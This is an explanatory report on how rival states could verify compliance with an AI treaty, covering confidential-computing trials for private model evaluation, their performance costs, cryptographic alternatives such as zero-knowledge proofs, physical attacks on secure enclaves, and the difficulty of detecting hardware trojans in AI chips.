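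Random replacement would work better if the scoring rule were public. If the test has 1,000 equally weighted questions and the machine releases only a verdict, a single camouflage question can move the score by at most 0.1 percentage points and will rarely change the verdict. To learn anything reliably, the verifier would have to fill much of the test with such questions, and replacing some of them would probably change the result. This argument fails if the verifier can also hide its scoring code, so the prover has good reason to insist on seeing that code.

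The prover can always refuse a test it considers suspicious. But a prover that has broken the rules could refuse an honest test and give the same reason, and the verifier could not easily tell the two cases apart.

### Trials between organisations

In 2024, staff from the UK AI Safety Institute (since renamed the AI Security Institute) and the AI company Anthropic tried a small version of the two-party test. They worked with OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops PySyft, a program for computing on other people's private data. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues explain in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* that both sides used public stand-ins for their secrets. GPT-2, an old open model, replaced Anthropic's models, and five rows of a biology dataset replaced the institute's questions. The test ran in Microsoft's cloud on an H100 GPU and an AMD processor.

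Each side first published a mock version of its file, with the same format but invented content, so that a researcher could write the test without seeing the real files. The two organisations then reviewed and signed the code, checked the machine's report and approved the run. The process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds with everybody on one call. Transferring the files, running the model and returning the result took only 1 minute and 11 seconds, or about 4% of the total. The rest was spent writing the test and agreeing to it, even though the test was tiny and the two organisations were friendly. Participants found the technical detail hard to follow and asked for something as simple as the padlock in a web browser.

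*Attestable Audits* (2025) also uses trusted hardware, and lets users as well as auditors verify that a model complies with a standard without exposing the model or sensitive data. A treaty might need something similar if other member states wanted to confirm a result that the prover and verifier had produced. The proposal still depends on the companies that supply the hardware.

OpenMined acknowledges in *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* that the 2024 pilot missed its main goal because neither side had put a real secret at risk. Both sides did so in a larger trial in 2026. Google DeepMind supplied Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a proprietary model, and the research institute AVERI tested it on unpublished questions from AILuminate, a safety benchmark run by the industry consortium MLCommons. Singapore's AI safety institute then tested the model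 on its own secret questions, designed to elicit content that would be harmful in Singapore. According to OpenMined, the testers could not see the model's weights, and Google DeepMind could not see the questions or the model's responses.

The testers had good reason to keep their questions secret. Trask and colleagues cite an earlier study that found strong evidence that test questions had leaked into the training of roughly half of the 31 models it examined. Such leaks can happen by accident.

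The 2026 trial is the best evidence so far that two organisations will entrust real secrets to such a system. But the test ran in Google's own cloud, and many of the people who wrote about it work for Google. Trask and colleagues' security argument depends on the cloud provider and the chip manufacturer not colluding against the user. When the provider also owns the model, the testers have to make this assumption about the company they are testing. A verifier would be in the same position if the prover hosted the machine.

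More trials may follow. NIST, the US standards agency, plans to use PySyft in a collaboration with OpenMined on AI evaluations with sensitive data.

### The cost in speed

Confidential computing slows a machine down because the chips have to encrypt and decrypt the data they exchange. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) measured the slowdown on a server with eight B200 GPUs and an Intel processor. Asad and Grunseid, who work for a company called Confidential.ai, ran each task with the protection on and off, using the same hardware and files.

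| Task | Slowdown |
|---|---|
| Running a model on one GPU, with well-chosen settings and patched software | Under 1% |
| Running a large model on four GPUs, with well-chosen settings | About 1.5% |
| Running the same model on eight GPUs, with well-chosen settings | About 3% |
| Running a model with unsuitable software or settings, or on long inputs with short answers | 30–40% |
| Training a model on eight GPUs | 10–13% |

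The worst slowdowns come mostly from the many small commands that the main processor sends to the GPU. Sending one takes about 3.5 microseconds normally and 15.7 with confidential computing on. Asad and Grunseid wrote a program that imitates one step of text generation, which needs about 181 commands. When the processor sent them one by one, the protection lengthened the step from 2.6 to 6.4 milliseconds. When it sent them as one prepared batch, the step took about 2.6 milliseconds with the protection and 2.5 without.

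The 10–13% slowdown in training comes entirely from encrypting the large amounts of data that the GPUs exchange. A 100-day training run would take between 110 and 115 days. Harack and colleagues point out, however, that only the checking machine strictly needs confidential computing, and that the prover could train without it if other trusted devices recorded what its data centre was doing. A 3% slowdown hardly matters for a test that lasts a few hours.

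Sources disagree about whether confidential computing works on more than one GPU at a time. It did not on Gu and colleagues' H100 server, and some later accounts still treat this as a general limit. Asad and Grunseid's measurements show that the limit no longer holds for B200 GPUs, at least for eight of them in one server with encrypted links. Surveys can easily become outdated in this way. For example, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, April 2026) rates 20 mechanisms from published sources and takes the more conservative view when those sources disagree.

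One such server would be enough for the test in the opening case. A trillion parameters at eight bits each fill 1,000 gigabytes, and eight B200s together have about 1,460 gigabytes of usable memory. But Asad and Grunseid didn't measure transfers between servers, so their figures don't show how much confidential computing would slow a training run on thousands of GPUs. Larger clusters may also leak more. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues warn that the timing of messages between GPUs could reveal information about a model. Asad and Grunseid also measured only speed, not whether the protection would withstand an attack.

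Baker and colleagues add that a state may have to replace chips that lack good enough security features before it can use this approach. AI chips are expensive, and speed tests would not measure this cost.

### Other ways to compute on secrets

Three cryptographic techniques have similar aims but rely less on hardware.

In secure multiparty computation, each party splits its secret into random-looking pieces and spreads them over several computers. The computers calculate with the pieces, and the parties reconstruct only the final result. The classic example is two millionaires who want to know which of them is richer without revealing how much they have.

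Homomorphic encryption allows a computer to calculate with encrypted data without decrypting them. The earlier RSA example, with the public numbers 33 and 3 and the secret number 7, allows this for multiplication. Cubing 2 and 3 encrypts them as 8 and 27. A computer that has only these encrypted values can multiply them to get 216, then divide by 33 to get a remainder of 18. The holder of the secret number raises 18 to the seventh power, divides by 33 and gets a remainder of 6, which is 2 times 3. Modern schemes support addition as well as multiplication, so a computer could in principle use them to run a whole AI model on encrypted data.

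Verifiable computing attaches a mathematical proof to a result. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) explains that checking the proof typically takes much less computation than repeating the calculation. Zero-knowledge versions can also hide the inputs, but other proofs don't necessarily hide anything. Harack and colleagues add that such a proof shows a computation took place but doesn't rule out that the prover ran others too.

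| Technique | What it hides | What it proves | What the parties must trust | Cost for a large model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidential computing | Data and, if desired, code, from the operator and the other party | Which program the machine loaded | The chips, their manufacturer and the software in the TEE | A few per cent when running a model |
| Secure multiparty computation | Each party's data from the others | A correct result, if the protocol guards against cheats | The cryptography, their own computers and, in some versions, that not too many parties collude | Very high, with heavy traffic between the computers |
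| Homomorphic encryption | Data from the computer that does the calculation | Nothing by itself | The cryptography and whoever holds the decryption key | Very high |
| Verifiable computing | Nothing by itself; the inputs in zero-knowledge versions | That a given program produced this result from these inputs | The cryptography and the computer that checks the proof | Very high to produce a proof, low to check it |

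Confidential computing is currently the only technique fast enough to test the largest models, but it also requires the most trust in hardware. Trask and colleagues accept that nobody outside Intel or AMD can rebuild the lowest layers of firmware from source code. They are somewhat reassured that these layers are the same for every customer, so a cloud provider cannot alter them to target one victim. That may reassure a customer who fears a targeted attack, but it does not help a state that distrusts the manufacturer.

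## The argument for verifying from the ground up

Confidential computing leaves two rival states relying on a chip that at least one of them has reason to distrust. Harack and colleagues argue that this problem is general, and that a claim made with a digital system usually has to be verified "from the ground up", starting with the hardware. Their argument has four steps:

1. A digital claim is only as credible as every layer that could falsify it.
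2. Attestation and confidential computing move trust down to a chip and its secret key, but do not remove the need for it.
3. In a compliance check the prover usually holds the machine, and a capable state with unrestricted physical access may be able to defeat the machine's protections.
4. The two sides therefore have to verify the chip, its supply chain and its surroundings too.

If the argument is right, better software and better signatures cannot replace hardware inspection, which is slower and more intrusive.

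### Every layer that could falsify a claim

Harack and colleagues give the example of a web page. A reader who believes what the page says is relying on the website's software, the networks that carried the page, and the server's operating system, memory, processors and data centre. In the opening case, the claim is the word "compliant". A dishonest test program could print it whatever the score. An operating system that alters the program's output could produce the same result, as could a processor that miscalculates when it detects a certain input.

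Careful work on one layer does not make up for neglect of another. Suppose a stack has six layers, each with an independent 95% chance of being sound. The chance that all six are sound is 0.95⁶, or about 74%. If the two sides raise five of the layers to 99.9% but leave the sixth at 95%, the chance that the whole stack is sound is still below 95%.

People use online banking without examining the bank's processors, but they can complain to a regulator or go to court if money disappears, and the bank has little to gain from cheating them. Rival states have no such court and may have a great deal to gain from cheating each other.

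The first step covers only the trusted computing base for the claim in question. It can leave out the cooling system, for example, because a fault there is unlikely to turn "violation" into "compliant". The step is also unnecessary for results that can be checked without trusting the machine that produced them. Anyone can confirm that 33 is 3 times 11 by multiplying the two numbers, whichever computer found them. Few claims about AI models are this simple to verify, though cryptography can make more of them easy to check.

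### From many layers to one chip

Chip companies accept much of this reasoning. NVIDIA's white paper *Confidential Compute on NVIDIA Hopper H100* advises customers to verify the hardware first and work upwards, because each layer relies on the one below. The chain ends at a root "that can be inherently trusted". It also warns that a host which has merely started up correctly has "implicitly trusted the hardware vendors", and recommends attestation as an extra step. But the chip signs the attestation report with a key that NVIDIA put into it. In a later description of its Blackwell chips, NVIDIA calls this key the foundation of the attestation chain.

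Relying on a TEE is still worthwhile because it removes the need to trust the hypervisor and the server's administrators. *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (Schneier on Security, 2025) explains that a TEE separates the party that runs the chip from the party that secures it and the party that controls the data. In the cloud, these are usually three organisations with different interests. Under a treaty, the prover might run chips designed by a company under its own jurisdiction, so the parties running and securing the chips could easily work together.

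Concentrating trust also makes a failure more damaging. If the chip's key leaks, reports signed with it are worthless, however carefully the two sides checked the software. Gu and colleagues describe NVIDIA's system as proprietary, highly complex and difficult to inspect, so an outsider can hardly estimate how likely such a failure is.

### The prover holds the machine

Most of the hardware that a treaty covers would be in the prover's own buildings. Harack and colleagues write that for states as capable as the great powers, unrestricted physical access "undermines all potential hardware governance". They argue that nobody can guarantee that a given state will fail to break a chip, though they don't claim that every state can break every chip. They add that most hardware and software has turned out to have serious security flaws, and they advise treating any system as vulnerable unless it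 has survived years or decades of extreme scrutiny.

In 2025, researchers from Purdue University and Georgia Tech who had physical access to servers obtained attestation keys with equipment that cost less than $1,000, according to SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys From Intel and AMD*.

The manufacturers did not dispute the result, but replied that their products do not promise protection against such attacks. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) repeats the company's earlier position that physical attacks of this type are out of scope. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) gives the same reason for planning no fix. NVIDIA's threat model for the H100 includes "basic" physical attacks but excludes "sophisticated" ones. NVIDIA's system also depends on the confidential virtual machine of an Intel or AMD processor, so the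 gap in those processors' protection affects the GPU.

These exclusions are reasonable for ordinary customers, because a cloud company keeps its servers behind locked doors and would lose business if customers caught it tampering with them. But a state under a treaty holds the machine itself, has plenty of time and possibly a strong motive, and can employ more specialists than a university can.

A verifier cannot rely on repairs that a manufacturer has no obligation to make, although manufacturers sometimes make them. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* explains that the company began releasing fixes in December 2025 for another flaw that required physical access, even though the flaw was outside its threat model.

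The 2025 result concerns particular processors and does not show that a chip built to resist states would also fail. Harack and colleagues consider tamper resistance, which makes alterations harder, and tamper evidence, which makes them visible, both very difficult to achieve against a state with time and money. The third step looks realistic, at least for the chips that data centres use today.

Harack and colleagues point out that frequent pings show the hardware is unchanged only if the prover has not copied its keys. With a copy, a second machine could answer the pings while the prover altered the first.

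### Would guards solve the problem?

One reply is to stop people from reaching the machine. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a post by an employee of Ritual, a company building a blockchain that uses TEEs, concludes that trusting the data centre's physical security is the most practical approach for now. It argues that the largest cloud companies have armed guards, biometric locks and constant surveillance. An attacker would have to bring equipment past all of these, attach it to a running server and retrieve the data, and any accomplice might talk.

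The post also explains the limits of this trust. An insider may already have access. A government can compel the cloud company to cooperate in secret. According to the post, the US issued over 11,000 national security letters in 2023. These letters demand records and forbid the recipient to tell the customer. A prover state would have even less difficulty, because it writes the laws that bind its data centres and may employ the guards.

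Guards also can't stop a host from attacking through software. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with Fabricked* describes a flaw that let a malicious cloud host forge attestation reports. Intel's *TDXRay* (2026) responds to a claim that a malicious host could infer sensitive data from confidential virtual machines. Intel says software inside the TEE can prevent this by following the company's security guidance, which makes the programmers responsible for part of the protection.

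Guarding the hardware works better if both sides do it. Harack and colleagues suggest that inspectors work intensively at the site while the hardware is being installed and return later at random or on request. Between visits, cameras, acoustic detectors and other sensors would watch for tampering. They think most of these measures would not reduce the prover's security. But they cite research concluding that few institutions, if any, could withstand a sustained attack by the world's most capable attackers, and they know of no civilian AI data centre that people believe could do so.

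A jointly guarded building could restore much of the guarantee. This is consistent with the argument, because the verifier would then be checking the machine's surroundings, as the fourth step requires.

#### Attesting who has the machine

An ordinary attestation report doesn't show whether the machine is guarded. According to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a report from a confidential virtual machine in Google's cloud carried no Google signature when the post appeared, so nobody could distinguish it from a report made in a basement on the same type of processor with the same firmware.

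The post discusses two remedies. With Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsement, a data-centre operator signs a statement that it controls a particular processor. Resetting the processor gives it a new identity and cancels the old statement. Intel had published the specification but not the tools, and AMD had announced no equivalent. In Proof of Cloud, a project by several blockchain companies, human witnesses confirm that a particular provider has possession of a machine. They must check each processor individually, so the method does not suit large numbers of processors.

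Either remedy would assure a cloud customer that the machine is not in someone's basement. But a signed statement that the prover's own company holds the machine would add little for a verifier, whose concern is that the prover has it. Witnesses from both states would be more useful, particularly if they stayed or left sensors behind.

Location checks based on the speed of light have a similar weakness. They show roughly where the responding key is, but not whether somebody has opened the machine, so a copied key in the next room would pass.

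### How much hardware the argument covers

If physical access can defeat a chip's protections, the two sides need to know that the chip was sound when it arrived and that nobody has altered it since. Harack and colleagues therefore extend the argument to the supply chain of any component that inspectors cannot verify after manufacture, including advanced chips.

The argument applies only to machines whose reports the parties have to trust, so inspectors need not examine every GPU in the country. Harack and colleagues suggest placing simpler, trusted devices around untrusted chips to record or restrict what goes in and out. The untrusted chips could then do the heavy computing, even if they were old models or too complicated to inspect. This would greatly reduce the amount of hardware to verify, provided the chips had no other way to communicate.

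Harack and colleagues also deliberately assume a hard case, in which militaries and intelligence agencies use AI for secret purposes and a treaty may have to cover those uses. Commercial confidential computing in a well-guarded building might be enough for a less sensitive agreement, but they leave open whether it would satisfy states when more is at stake.

### Encrypted channels

A verifier in one country may want the result from a checking machine in another. The message may pass through dozens of cables and routers, some owned by strangers. Neither side needs to inspect them if the two endpoints are secure and recognise each other's public keys, because encryption then prevents anyone in between from reading the message or changing it unnoticed.

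The network can still lose or block a message, but if messages are numbered, the recipient can see that one is missing. Harack and colleagues add that someone could store the encrypted data today and decrypt it years later with a quantum computer. Some encryption methods should resist this, but the most common ones today do not. Test questions about weapons of mass destruction could still be dangerous by then, though a model's weights may be obsolete.

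This exception applies only to the part of the stack between the two machines. If one of the machines is compromised, an attacker can read the data there before encryption or after decryption.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

Some cryptographic proofs are a more serious exception. According to Harack and colleagues, a verifier can check them on its own computer without knowing anything about the machine that produced them. A zero-knowledge proof convinces the verifier that a statement is true while revealing nothing else.

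A small example shows how this is possible. The prover publishes the numbers 33 and 31 and claims to know a secret number whose square leaves a remainder of 31 when divided by 33. The secret is 8, since 8² is 64. One round of the proof goes like this:

1. The prover picks a random number, say 5, and sends the remainder of its square, 25.
2. The verifier tosses a coin.
3. If it lands heads, the prover reveals the 5, and the verifier checks that its square is 25.
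4. If it lands tails, the prover multiplies 5 by the secret, which gives 40, and sends the remainder, 7. The verifier squares 7 and gets a remainder of 16. It then multiplies 25 by 31, which gives 775, and checks that this also leaves 16.

A cheat who doesn't know the secret can prepare for heads or for tails but not for both, because anyone who could answer both could find the secret by dividing one answer by the other (using remainders after division by 33, 7 divided by 5 is 8). A cheat therefore has a one in two chance of passing each round, and less than a one in a million chance of passing 20 rounds. The verifier sees only one of the two answers in each round, and that answer by itself is a random number. Real versions replace 33 with a number so large that nobody knows a practical way to find the secret.

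The verifier never has to ask what computer the prover used. A rigged machine could produce wrong answers, but they would fail the check.

For an AI model, the statement might be "the model whose weights match this commitment gives this answer to this question". Many proof systems translate the model's arithmetic into equations between polynomials and test them at random points. Two different straight lines cross at most once, and two different polynomials of degree d agree at no more than d points. If the prover has made a mistake or cheated, the two sides of an equation differ, and a point picked at random from N possibilities hides the difference with a probability of at most

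P = d/N

With a degree of one billion and 10⁷⁶ possible points, this is at most one in 10⁶⁷, so the verifier can be practically certain of the answer without repeating the calculation.

#### What the proofs cost

Producing the proof is the slow part. zkLLM, a 2024 system, needed about 803 seconds on one GPU to prove a single pass of text through the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2. Without a proof, such a pass takes a modern GPU around a second or less. Researchers have reduced the overhead since then, but proofs for large models still take a lot of computation, and a company that serves millions of users could not afford to prove every answer.

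However, a verifier doesn't need to check every answer. Checking 300 random answers would probably expose a 1% violation rate, and at zkLLM's speed this would take 67 GPU-hours, or 40 minutes on 100 GPUs. If GPU time grows in proportion to the model's size, the same audit of a trillion-parameter model would take 100 GPUs about two days. This rough extrapolation suggests that a large data centre could already spare the GPUs for spot checks.

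#### What the proofs leave open

Normally, whoever produces the proof must have all the calculation's inputs. If the prover produces it on its own computers, it can keep its weights private, but it has to see the verifier's questions. Zero-knowledge proofs of this type therefore cannot replace the checking machine in the opening case, where both sides have secrets. Standard proof systems for AI models also require the prover to publish the model's architecture, such as the number and size of its layers, which it may want to hide.

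A proof also doesn't show that its inputs are true. Allen and colleagues give the example of a program that fetches a weather report. Trusted computing can show which website the report came from, but not that it rained. Similarly, a prover could give a valid proof about a training run on a dataset that it had invented for the inspectors.

As with attestation, the largest gap is undeclared computation. Correct proofs for a harmless model do not rule out a forbidden one running on other chips, so the verifier again needs evidence about hardware. A verifier can use a zero-knowledge proof to check a claim about one particular computation without that evidence, but the proof does not show that the prover did nothing else. Harack and colleagues still want research on these proofs to continue, because a major advance could change which agreements states can verify.

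### Where the checking stops

The argument for verifying from the ground up leads to an endless series of checks if every tool needs another tool to check it. For example, an inspector may examine a chip with an electron microscope, but the microscope's images come from a computer with its own chips. The cameras that guard the machine also contain chips.

Verification in commercial systems ends with trusting the manufacturer. Customers accept NVIDIA's "inherently trusted" root of trust as a starting assumption, but a rival state has no reason to do so.

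Each state can instead stop at a device it trusts unilaterally, such as a laptop it picks at random from a shop. A rival would have to tamper with many laptops to be sure of reaching that one. Unilateral trust is enough for checking signatures and zero-knowledge proofs, but not for a machine that holds both sides' secrets.

Verification can also stop at a part so simple that both sides can understand it completely, such as a length of optical fibre, which has no software to alter. Harack and colleagues recommend concentrating verification on relatively simple hardware for this reason. But simple parts cannot run a large model, and can only confine and monitor the complicated machine that does.

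Several imperfect checks can also catch more cheating together than any one of them would alone. Harack and colleagues calculate that if a cheat has a 20% chance of getting past one check and a 5% chance of getting past another, it has a 1% chance of getting past both, assuming the checks fail independently. If every trick that beats the stronger check also beats the weaker one, the chance stays at 5% and the weaker check adds nothing. Two cameras with the same flawed chip could fail this way, so the tools need different designs and suppliers.

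Extra machines help the verifier more than the prover. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* makes this point about networks in which several operators run the same program. A single honest operator can expose a false result, but a secret can leak if any operator is dishonest. If three machines each have an independent 10% chance of being compromised, there is only a 0.1% chance that all three are compromised, but a 27% chance that at least one is. A design that relies on redundant devices must therefore also stop each device from sending secrets out.

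The verifier can stop when the checks are good enough to deter a covert adversary. Such an adversary has to get past every check on every attempt, so the verifier doesn't need to prove that each camera and microscope is sound.

This is probably the most practical place for the verifier to stop, but it has weaknesses. A state could practise in secret on identical equipment until it was confident of success. It could also blame a failed check on a fault. Harack and colleagues note that AI chips often break down, so a chip that stops responding is not reliable evidence of tampering. The two sides would need an agreed way to investigate faults, or the threat of exposure would be a much weaker deterrent.

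The threat of exposure also cannot undo a leak of the prover's weights, so before loading them, the prover needs to know what the chips inside the machine can do.

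## Verifying the chips

A chip in the checking machine could contain a hardware trojan, a circuit that isn't in the chip's design. It might store the prover's weights where somebody could collect them later, or change "violation" to "compliant" when the chip receives a certain input. No software update can remove the trojan, and measured boot, which records only code and settings, cannot reveal it.

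Becker, Regazzoni and colleagues (2013) noted in *Stealthy Dopant-Level Hardware Trojans* that nobody had yet found a real hardware trojan and that every known example came from academic research. The published experiments therefore show what an attacker could do, but they don't show that any state has done it.

Ordinary testing is unlikely to find a trojan that waits for a trigger. If the trigger is one particular 64-bit number, a tester who tries a billion numbers a second could need up to 585 years to find it. Inspectors could compare a chip's power use with that of a chip they know to be good, but Becker and colleagues ask where they would get one. The two sides could measure a chip first and then take it apart to confirm that it was good. However, chips of the same design always differ slightly, and that variation might hide a small trojan. Inspectors therefore have to examine the circuits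 directly.

### Taking a chip apart

A chip is a stack of thin layers. The transistors, which are tiny switches, are at the bottom, and many layers of metal wiring above connect them. Designers mostly choose standard cells from a library instead of drawing each transistor. A standard cell is a small group of transistors that does one simple job, such as checking whether two inputs are both 1. Designers send the finished layout to a foundry, a factory that makes chips for other companies. The foundry turns the layout into masks, the stencils it uses to print each layer.

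An inspector can reverse the process, though this destroys the chip. The inspector photographs a layer with an electron microscope, grinds or etches it away, and repeats this until the whole chip is mapped. Software then compares the pictures with the layout file.

The best public test of this method is *Red Team vs. Blue Team* by Puschner, Moos and colleagues, from 2023. They used four chips that Moos had designed earlier, from the 90, 65, 40 and 28 nanometre process generations (a smaller number means smaller features). The "red team" could not add trojans to finished chips, so it altered the layout files in ten random places per chip. The "blue team" then had to find where chip and file differed, without knowing where to look. It removed the silicon from the back of each chip and photographed only the bottom layer, which contains the cells.

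| | 90 nm | 65 nm | 40 nm | 28 nm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cells in the chip | 453,850 | 571,060 | 917,819 | 1,467,851 |
| Area examined (mm²) | 2.09 | 1.85 | 1.05 | 0.96 |
| Changes found, out of 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 7 |
| False alarms | 136 | 6 | 15 | 360 |
| Hours of imaging | 34 | 23 | 53 | 36 |

The blue team found 37 of the 40 changes. The three it missed were all on the 28-nanometre chip, where the red team had swapped one working cell for another. The team found every working cell placed where the layout showed only filler, as these were easier to spot. Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips* explains that a speck of dust can hide a whole row of cells on the smallest chip. The researchers expected a clean room, a specialised microscope and better software to improve the results.

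These chips were tiny compared with an AI chip. NVIDIA's H100 covers about 800 square millimetres, and at the pace of the 28-nanometre test, one microscope would need about 3.4 years to photograph one layer. The H100's features are also smaller, so the inspector would need sharper pictures and more of them. Leading-edge chips have dozens of layers, according to Harack and colleagues. A hundred microscopes could photograph one layer in less than two weeks, but people would then have to examine the false alarms. If the H100's 80 billion transistors came in cells of ten, the error rate of the 28-nanometre test would produce about two million false alarms.

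The blue team also had the chips' layout files, while NVIDIA keeps its layout files secret. Without them, an inspector would have to work out what billions of transistors do from the pictures alone. Harack and colleagues think this might be possible in theory but aren't sure it is feasible. The layout files also wouldn't help if the manufacturer had put the trojan in the official design, because the chip would match them.

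### Alterations that look right

Puschner and colleagues placed their changes at random, but a real attacker would choose changes that are hard to see. Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026), in *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*, re-examined the same images to find out whether such changes exist. They asked whether the three misses came from blurry images, which better equipment could fix, or from cells that really look alike.

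They compared the pattern of vias, the small vertical connections that show up as bright dots in the pictures. They combined 50 examples of each type of cell into one typical pattern to remove the effect of dust and blur, and compared every pair of cells that had the same width but did different jobs.

Most pairs of cells were easy to tell apart. The 28-nanometre library contained five pairs with identical patterns, the 90- and 40-nanometre libraries had one each, and the 65-nanometre library had some that were nearly identical. In many of the most similar pairs, one cell gives the opposite output of the other. An attacker who swapped them could reverse a decision inside the chip without changing what the inspector sees.

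The new method caught all the changes from the original test, with fewer false alarms on three of the four chips. But it would often miss a well-chosen swap. Dorschel and colleagues demonstrated this with the design of Ibex, a small open-source processor. By swapping a handful of look-alike cells, they made the processor treat every program as if it had the highest level of access. They did this only in simulation.

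Their remedy is for designers to avoid the look-alike pairs in a library, which software can identify. This has little effect on the chip's size or speed. The rule is useful for two states that design a chip together, but it doesn't help with chips that already exist.

Other alterations leave the cells' shape unchanged. Manufacturers add small amounts of other elements, called dopants, to silicon to control how it conducts electricity. Becker and colleagues showed that changing only the dopants can disable parts of a circuit without changing any wire or outline. In one example, based on the design of a random number generator in Intel processors, the altered circuit would produce keys that an attacker could guess, but its output would still pass a standard test of randomness. They concluded that optical inspection cannot guarantee that a chip is unaltered.

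Sugawara, Suzuki and colleagues (2015) later weakened this conclusion in *Reversing stealthy dopant-level circuits*. They removed a chip's layers down to the metal contacts that touch the silicon and found that the different dopants were visible in an electron microscope. This required up to 16 times as many pictures as imaging a metal layer. Dorschel and colleagues expect that uniformly good pictures of this kind would be costly and difficult to obtain across an entire chip.

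An inspector with enough time and money can find many alterations that ordinary pictures miss. But Dorschel and colleagues considered only attackers who swap cells from the same library, and they write that no practical defence exists against an attacker with essentially unlimited control over manufacture. A foundry that takes orders from a rival state could have nearly that much control.

### Seeing inside with X-rays

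Harack and colleagues claim that no known non-destructive technique can image the tens of billions of transistors in a leading-edge chip. The best candidate is X-ray ptychography. A machine moves a narrow X-ray beam across a sample in overlapping steps and records how the X-rays scatter at each one. A computer then works out what structure would produce that scattering, and with measurements from many angles it can build a three-dimensional picture.

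According to Fattaruso, in *Imaging advance enables 3D maps of the smallest microchips*, the X-ray imaging technique could until recently only resolve details down to about 15 nanometres, too coarse for the transistors in modern chips. In 2024, a team reached 4 nanometres using the synchrotron (a large particle accelerator that produces very bright X-rays) at Switzerland's Paul Scherrer Institute. The institute's *New X-ray world record* attributes the improvement to shorter exposures and a better algorithm. The sample came from a commercial chip of the 7-nanometre generation, so the picture was sharp enough for a fairly modern design.

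But the sample was very small. The team collected data for 40 hours at about 14,000 points a second, each point representing a cube 4 nanometres wide, for a total of roughly 130 cubic micrometres, or a cube about 5 micrometres wide. At 100 million transistors per square millimetre, the institute's figure for advanced chips, it would contain about 2,500 transistors. Covering an H100 would take some 32 million scans of this size. Fattaruso reports that a brighter beam could in theory shorten each scan to an hour, but running them one after another would still take more than 3,600 years.

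This may change, because the 2024 method was 170 times as fast as earlier work. Two more improvements of that size would cut the time from 3,600 years to about seven weeks. Such improvements aren't guaranteed, though, and the method needs a synchrotron, which few institutions own.

"Non-destructive" also has a narrower meaning here than an inspector might expect. Researchers often cut a small pillar out of the chip so that X-rays can pass through it from every side. This destroys the chip, although the pillar survives the scan. *Design of a 3000-pixel transition-edge sensor x-ray spectrometer for microcircuit tomography* (2022) states that its tabletop method disables the chip during preparation and counts as non-destructive only because researchers can repeat the measurement.

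A variant called laminography tilts a flat sample in the beam, which avoids the need for a pillar. *Accelerated deep self-supervised ptycho-laminography for three-dimensional nanoscale imaging of integrated circuits* (2023) used it on a chip of the 16-nanometre generation, for which earlier work had reported a resolution of 19 nanometres. The full procedure took 2,000 scans. Even then, parts of the picture remained ambiguous, especially the separation between layers, because the beam never passes through the tilted sample from some directions.

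Ordinary laboratories are further behind. *Using a 4-megapixel hybrid photon counting detector* (2026) gives the resolution of commercial X-ray machines for chip inspection as 300 to 1,000 nanometres. Some experimental machines have reached 100 to 150 nanometres, but they require more destructive preparation of the chip. For the sharpest images, chip companies still use electron microscopes that destroy the area they examine.

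Harack and colleagues are right about whole chips that a state wants to keep using. Their claim would be too strong if it meant that X-rays cannot resolve leading-edge circuits at all, because X-rays can already do this in tiny samples. The remaining obstacles are speed and the need to keep the chip working.

### Destroying some chips to trust the rest

If inspection destroys a chip, the two sides can still inspect a random sample from each batch and use the rest. As with training segments, if 1% of a large batch has been altered, a random sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one altered chip. This could expose a cheat who altered many chips, for example to hide a large training run from the chips' built-in counters.

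Sampling would be nearly useless if a single altered chip were enough to compromise a system. In a batch of 10,000 with one altered chip, a sample of 300 has only a 3% chance of including it. In an example from Harack and colleagues, one bad chip in a protected group of AI chips could give an outsider access to everything the group is processing. They add that nobody knows a way to prove that two chips are identical, so finding no altered chips in a sample is weak evidence about any particular chip that remains.

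The result is very different for a small checking machine. Suppose it needs eight chips, and the two sides order 308, choose eight at random, and destroy the other 300. If one of the 308 is altered, the chance that it ends up in the machine is 8 in 308, or 2.6%. Altering more chips would make discovery more likely. The chance is low because the two sides destroy nearly the whole batch, which they can afford to do when the machine needs few chips. At $30,000 each, 300 chips would cost $9 million, a small sum for a treaty between great powers.

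But these odds hold only if an inspector always recognises an altered chip. Nobody can guarantee that for a leading-edge processor, and examining just the bottom layers of 300 of them would take one microscope a thousand years. For a chip like the 90-nanometre one that Puschner and colleagues examined, ten microscopes could photograph the bottom layers of all 300 in about six weeks, though the wiring would take longer. Downstream inspection is therefore a realistic plan for a few small chips made with older technology, but a poor one for the processors that run the model.

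### Making the chips together

Both sides could instead watch the chip being designed and made. They would first agree on the layout file and record its hash. Inspectors at the foundry would check that the file had not changed, compare the masks with it, and follow the silicon wafers from one machine to the next until the finished chips were in sealed packages.

Inspectors who witness a chip's fabrication could catch some alterations more easily than by examining the finished chip under a microscope. For example, a foundry uses masks to control where it adds dopants, so inspectors could compare these masks with the agreed layout. They would also have less to check, because one set of masks produces thousands of chips. However, making a chip takes hundreds of steps over several months. Inspectors would have to understand the process well enough to notice a wrong setting, and they would have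 to make sure that nobody swaps in a second set of masks at night.

#### The trade-secret objection

An inspector who understands the manufacturing process well enough to verify the chips has also learned how to copy much of it. Harack and colleagues say that TSMC, the Taiwanese foundry that makes most cutting-edge chips, and NVIDIA owe their lead partly to keeping such knowledge secret. Their governments would see the loss of these secrets as an economic threat and possibly a military one, and Harack and colleagues expect intense resistance. Ansari describes how American export controls already restrict China's access to advanced AI chips and to the machines that make them. The US government is therefore unlikely to let Chinese engineers watch those machines at work.

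Harack and colleagues identify one way states could build verification into the fastest chips. Someone would have to develop a procedure that lets inspectors verify production without learning its secrets, and no such procedure exists yet.

#### Older processes

The objection is weaker for older processes, which many companies in several countries, including China, already know how to run. Inspectors would learn less, and they could also check the finished chips under a microscope.

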